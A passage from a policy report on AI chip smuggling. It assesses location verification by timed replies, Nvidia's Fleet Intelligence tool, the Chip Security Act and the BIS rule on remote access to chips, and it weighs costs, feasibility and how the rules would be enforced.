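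The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Timed replies caught at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. This result depends on the assumptions behind the scenarios, and nobody has good data on how often smugglers would defeat either method. Feldgoise said that timed replies have "serious limitations" and that the amount of smuggling they would deter is unknowable. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

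Cost estimates vary widely, even those from IAPS. The 2024 paper says a system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes to IAPS an estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. That comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. At that price, $1 million would pay for only 13 servers for three years. The lower figure might be for renting space on existing cloud servers, or for covering only the countries where smuggling is most likely.

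Even $12.5 million is only about a tenth of the $120 million that one Chinese company agreed to pay for smuggled servers. Neither estimate includes the staff needed to investigate alarms, who could easily cost more than the landmarks.

### From the H100 prototype to Fleet Intelligence

Transformer reported that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, using landmarks hosted on Google's cloud. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, also cites the H100 demonstrations. They show that the method can run on a chip designed before the bill existed and that landmarks don't need special hardware, but not how the method would perform against a determined smuggler.

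Nvidia has since built its own tool. In December 2025 a Reuters report, published in The Standard as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, described software that could indicate which country a chip was in, partly from time delays. Nvidia presented it as a way for data centres to monitor their chips' health and performance. It stressed that the service was opt-in and that its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Nvidia made the service, called Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026. Software on the customer's machines sends data to Nvidia's cloud service, which can also check cryptographically that the chips are genuine.

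An optional tool does little against smuggling, because smugglers won't install it. Nvidia began making Fleet Intelligence mandatory in November 2026, while facing investigations and questions from Congress about Megaspeed. It first told cloud companies in Southeast Asia that they had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cited Bloomberg. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

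The tool's coverage is still small. Nvidia says it monitors more than 100,000 chips, but Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. Nvidia has not given a start date for the new requirement or said what will happen to customers that refuse. Voltgrid News reports that the cryptographic check works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. That leaves out the H100 and H200, which were involved in the Hao Global case, even though the prototype ran on an H100.

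In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with customers in Malaysia, told Martin (2026) that the new American rules were "another hurdle", but that his company would gladly use the tool if it helped customers get approval. His answer supports IAPS's 2024 argument that reliable checks could make it easier to sell chips to countries that the US would otherwise restrict.

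Letting Nvidia check its own customers also creates a conflict of interest, since it can lose sales if it finds a problem. Chris McGuire argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that the Megaspeed affair illustrates the risks of leaving enforcement to private companies. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Independent landmarks, or outside auditors with access to the results, would reduce the need to trust the seller.

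### Is it feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026).

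Foster's account is not strong evidence by itself. He wants the bill to pass, and he said Nvidia never put anything in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story. But Foster once worked as a particle physicist and designed computer chips. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed before he introduced the bill also agreed with him that the technology was readily available.

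Nvidia's own actions are better evidence. In October 2026 it avoided saying whether Fleet Intelligence could help prevent smuggling. By the end of November it was describing the tool as a way to verify chips' identity and location for government audits. The industry's largest company is making customers use location verification, so it is hard to call it infeasible. It is fairer to call it untested, because smugglers could decline to install the system and so have had little reason to attack it.

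The remaining dispute is whether the bill's 180-day deadline gives companies enough time. Transformer notes that some people consider it unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years. This objection applies only if the check needs new hardware. IAPS estimated that a software version could take as little as six months, and Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence about five months after announcing it, though the company had started work earlier.

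## What would the Chip Security Act and related proposals change?

Wildeford's position on the Chip Security Act is unclear. He argues for export controls in general, but someone who supports them could still prefer hiring inspectors to making companies track chips. His colleagues at IAPS have argued for location verification and several Washington groups have endorsed the bill, but neither is evidence of what he thinks of it or which version he would support.

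### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It covers two categories on the US export control list, 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. 3A090 contains advanced AI chips and 4A090 contains computers built around them, so exporters couldn't avoid the requirements by selling whole servers.

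The original version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to make exporters equip these products with location verification. Exporters would also have to tell BIS about credible evidence that a product had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. Commerce would then study whether to require further security mechanisms.

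The duty to report might have mattered in the Megaspeed case. If Nvidia had credible evidence of diversion when it reportedly blacklisted the company, the bill would have required it to tell BIS, which could have warned the suppliers that kept selling to Megaspeed. On its own, this duty would give companies a reason not to check on their chips, since a seller that never checks has nothing to report, but the location requirement would make them check.

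Buyers have most reason to worry about the study, because researchers have discussed mechanisms that slow or disable chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to wording in the bill against kill switches, but how much that protects buyers depends on the final text. A clause saying only that the Act doesn't require kill switches would protect buyers less than one that forbids Commerce to require them.

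### How the bill became looser

Huizenga redrafted the bill in July 2025. In August he prepared another version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, to attach to that year's defence bill, but that version didn't become law. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new text by 42 votes to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

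The committee's version gives Commerce a year instead of 180 days and is less specific about the method. Its central requirement, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), is a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", and only "to the maximum extent practicable". Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site would count. So would attestations, in which a company certifies where its chips are, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Commerce would decide which method to require.

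These methods differ greatly. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, Company-1 would presumably have signed any attestation its partners asked for. An audit announced in advance might have failed too, since the defendants allegedly had dummy servers ready. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, likewise argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, and that the word "periodic" doesn't guarantee either.

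One good reason to allow more than one method is that timed replies don't work for chips that are offline or in storage. Under the text, a strict commerce secretary could require timed replies wherever they work and audits elsewhere. But a lenient secretary might be able to accept a signed form, if courts considered it "reliable".

The longer deadline would also give smugglers more time. If the president signed the bill this month, 180 days would end in June 2027 and a year in December 2027. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that smugglers moved roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. At that pace, another 250,000 would reach China in the extra six months, though the Act would not have stopped all of them and the pace may have changed since 2025.

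### Cost and foreign trust

Timed replies would add little to an exporter's costs. The higher estimate attributed to IAPS for a network of landmark servers is $12.5 million a year. If companies exported a million covered chips annually, that would be $12.50 per chip, compared with a sale price of about $25,000. Most of the expense would come from investigating alarms and visiting sites, so exporters that choose audits to avoid tracking could pay more.

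Hoefer argues that useful location data would also require vast infrastructure and reliable cooperation between countries, neither of which exists. This objection is stronger against a system that tries to follow every chip than against one that looks for missing shipments of several hundred servers. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that software checks don't have to be foolproof, because a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips.

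CSIS also questions whether foreign customers would still trust American technology. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. China had its own reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, so its reaction is a poor guide to what buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf would do. Those buyers also have few alternatives, because Huawei makes few chips and they are far behind Nvidia's.

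Supporters reply that tracking would increase exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without tracking, BIS must choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and more exports, which allow more smuggling. A Malaysian company might well prefer a tracker to a long wait for a licence. The argument works only if Commerce makes licences easier to get for buyers who accept the checks.

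### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle chips if it can rent them in another country. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese companies get around the chip controls through the cloud and also lawfully buy large volumes of advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would do nothing about rental, because a location check doesn't show who is using a chip.

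BIS addressed this gap in November with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, although some coverage treated it as a proposal, and BIS is taking comments while it is in force. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it receives the chips.

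Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

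12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each, or a fortieth of the roughly 30,000 H100-equivalents that Z.ai says it used to train its GLM-5 models. The limit is low enough to affect serious model training. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't get around the limit by spreading a training run across connected buildings. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres, which would be useful for serving customers but much less so for training one large model.

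The rule leaves other openings. It exempts recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use, and BIS will consider licence applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Enforcement will also depend on knowing who the customer is. BIS requires data centres and exporters to investigate their customers' ownership, but a Chinese company could rent chips through a shell company, just as smugglers use shell companies to buy them.

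### More staff, sales notices and whistleblowers

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The commerce secretary can add more countries.

BIS staff have to review all these applications. Congress gave the bureau about $191 million for fiscal year 2025 and about $235 million for 2026. Even the larger budget is less than half the value of the servers that allegedly reached China through the Super Micro scheme in April and May 2025. In early 2025, BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. A CyberScoop op-ed noted that prosecutors had charged six men with chip smuggling in three weeks, and blamed the smuggling on both legal loopholes and lax enforcement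 of existing law.

More funding is the least controversial of the proposals linked to IAPS, and the others partly depend on it, because on-site audits need inspectors and a location alarm is useful only if someone follows it up. But extra staff would take time to train.

Another proposal would require sellers to notify BIS of chip sales. Where a sale needs no licence, BIS may not learn of it until long after the chips have moved. With notices from every seller, BIS could add up each buyer's purchases and check whether the buyer could plausibly use them. In the Super Micro case, for example, $510 million would buy about 2,550 eight-chip servers at $25,000 a chip. An eight-H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so running them all would take around 25 megawatts before cooling. A buyer with no data centre of that size would stand out. The November rule now gives BIS much of this information for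 the five countries, through licence applications and the reports on sales to American companies. But a smuggler could move its front company to a country that isn't on the list.

Whistleblower rewards rely instead on people who already know about a scheme. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay them 10–30% of the resulting fines. Suppose an employee reports that her company illegally sold $50 million of servers. BIS can fine a company up to twice the transaction's value, so the maximum fine would be $100 million, and an award from that fine would be between $10 million and $30 million. If the company had only $5 million left to collect, the award would fall to between $500,000 and $1.5 million.

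Grunewald argued for the Act in The Power Law. Rewards for reporting violations are well suited to catching chip smugglers because large schemes need many helpers. In the alleged Gatekeeper and Super Micro schemes, people changed labels, arranged freight and set up dummy servers, and any of them could have reported the scheme. A reward might also deter smugglers by making them trust one another less.

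The rewards would work best against established companies, which have money to pay fines and employees with careers to protect. They would do less against a shell company that has already sent its money abroad, or against a small group in which everyone took part and fears prosecution. BIS would also receive more false or useless tips and need staff to sort them. Still, an insider can explain who ordered the dummy servers and where the real ones went, which a location check can't show.

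### Does Washington still want to restrict China?

Better enforcement makes little difference if the government approves the sales. In June 2026 FDD noted that the chips Commerce had approved for China included a model that parts of China's defence industry had requested. A location check would only confirm that those chips had reached the Chinese buyers Commerce had approved.

The politics changed in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. According to Inquisitr's *Nvidia creates 3-member export control panel as Jensen Huang exits* (2026), which cites the Associated Press, he left after scrutiny of his relationship with a Chinese businesswoman who previously led Megaspeed. The Associated Press described her as an alleged spy. According to Bonifacic's *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (2026), Nvidia's board then created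 a committee to oversee export controls, and the company's trade compliance team now reports to it. Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned.

BIS announced the rule on rental and the five countries three days after the resignation. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the bureau credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. Crediting others is an odd way for a regulator to present its own rule, and it suggests the push came from elsewhere in the administration.

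*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to add three bills to the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already accepted them. One is the Chip Security Act. Another, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months, address remote access to chips overseas, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The third, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

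The Overwatch Act most directly addresses doubts about Washington's intentions, because it would limit the president's freedom to approve sales. The Chip Security Act would help enforce whatever limits exist but wouldn't set them. At a Senate hearing on the day of Scott's decision, Huang dropped his earlier denials and acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

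None of the three bills is law yet. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. But a popular bill can still be dropped before the final vote, as happened in 2025 when Nvidia, with White House support, got Congress to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill.

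If the Chip Security Act is left out this time, it will expire with the current Congress in early January and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, and according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*, they are already investigating Nvidia's Chinese sales and the administration's licensing. If the Act stays in, its effect will depend on the final text, which congressional leaders had not released by 4 December. Faisal's description of it, "location tracking or inventory monitoring", suggests that negotiators have kept the choice of methods.
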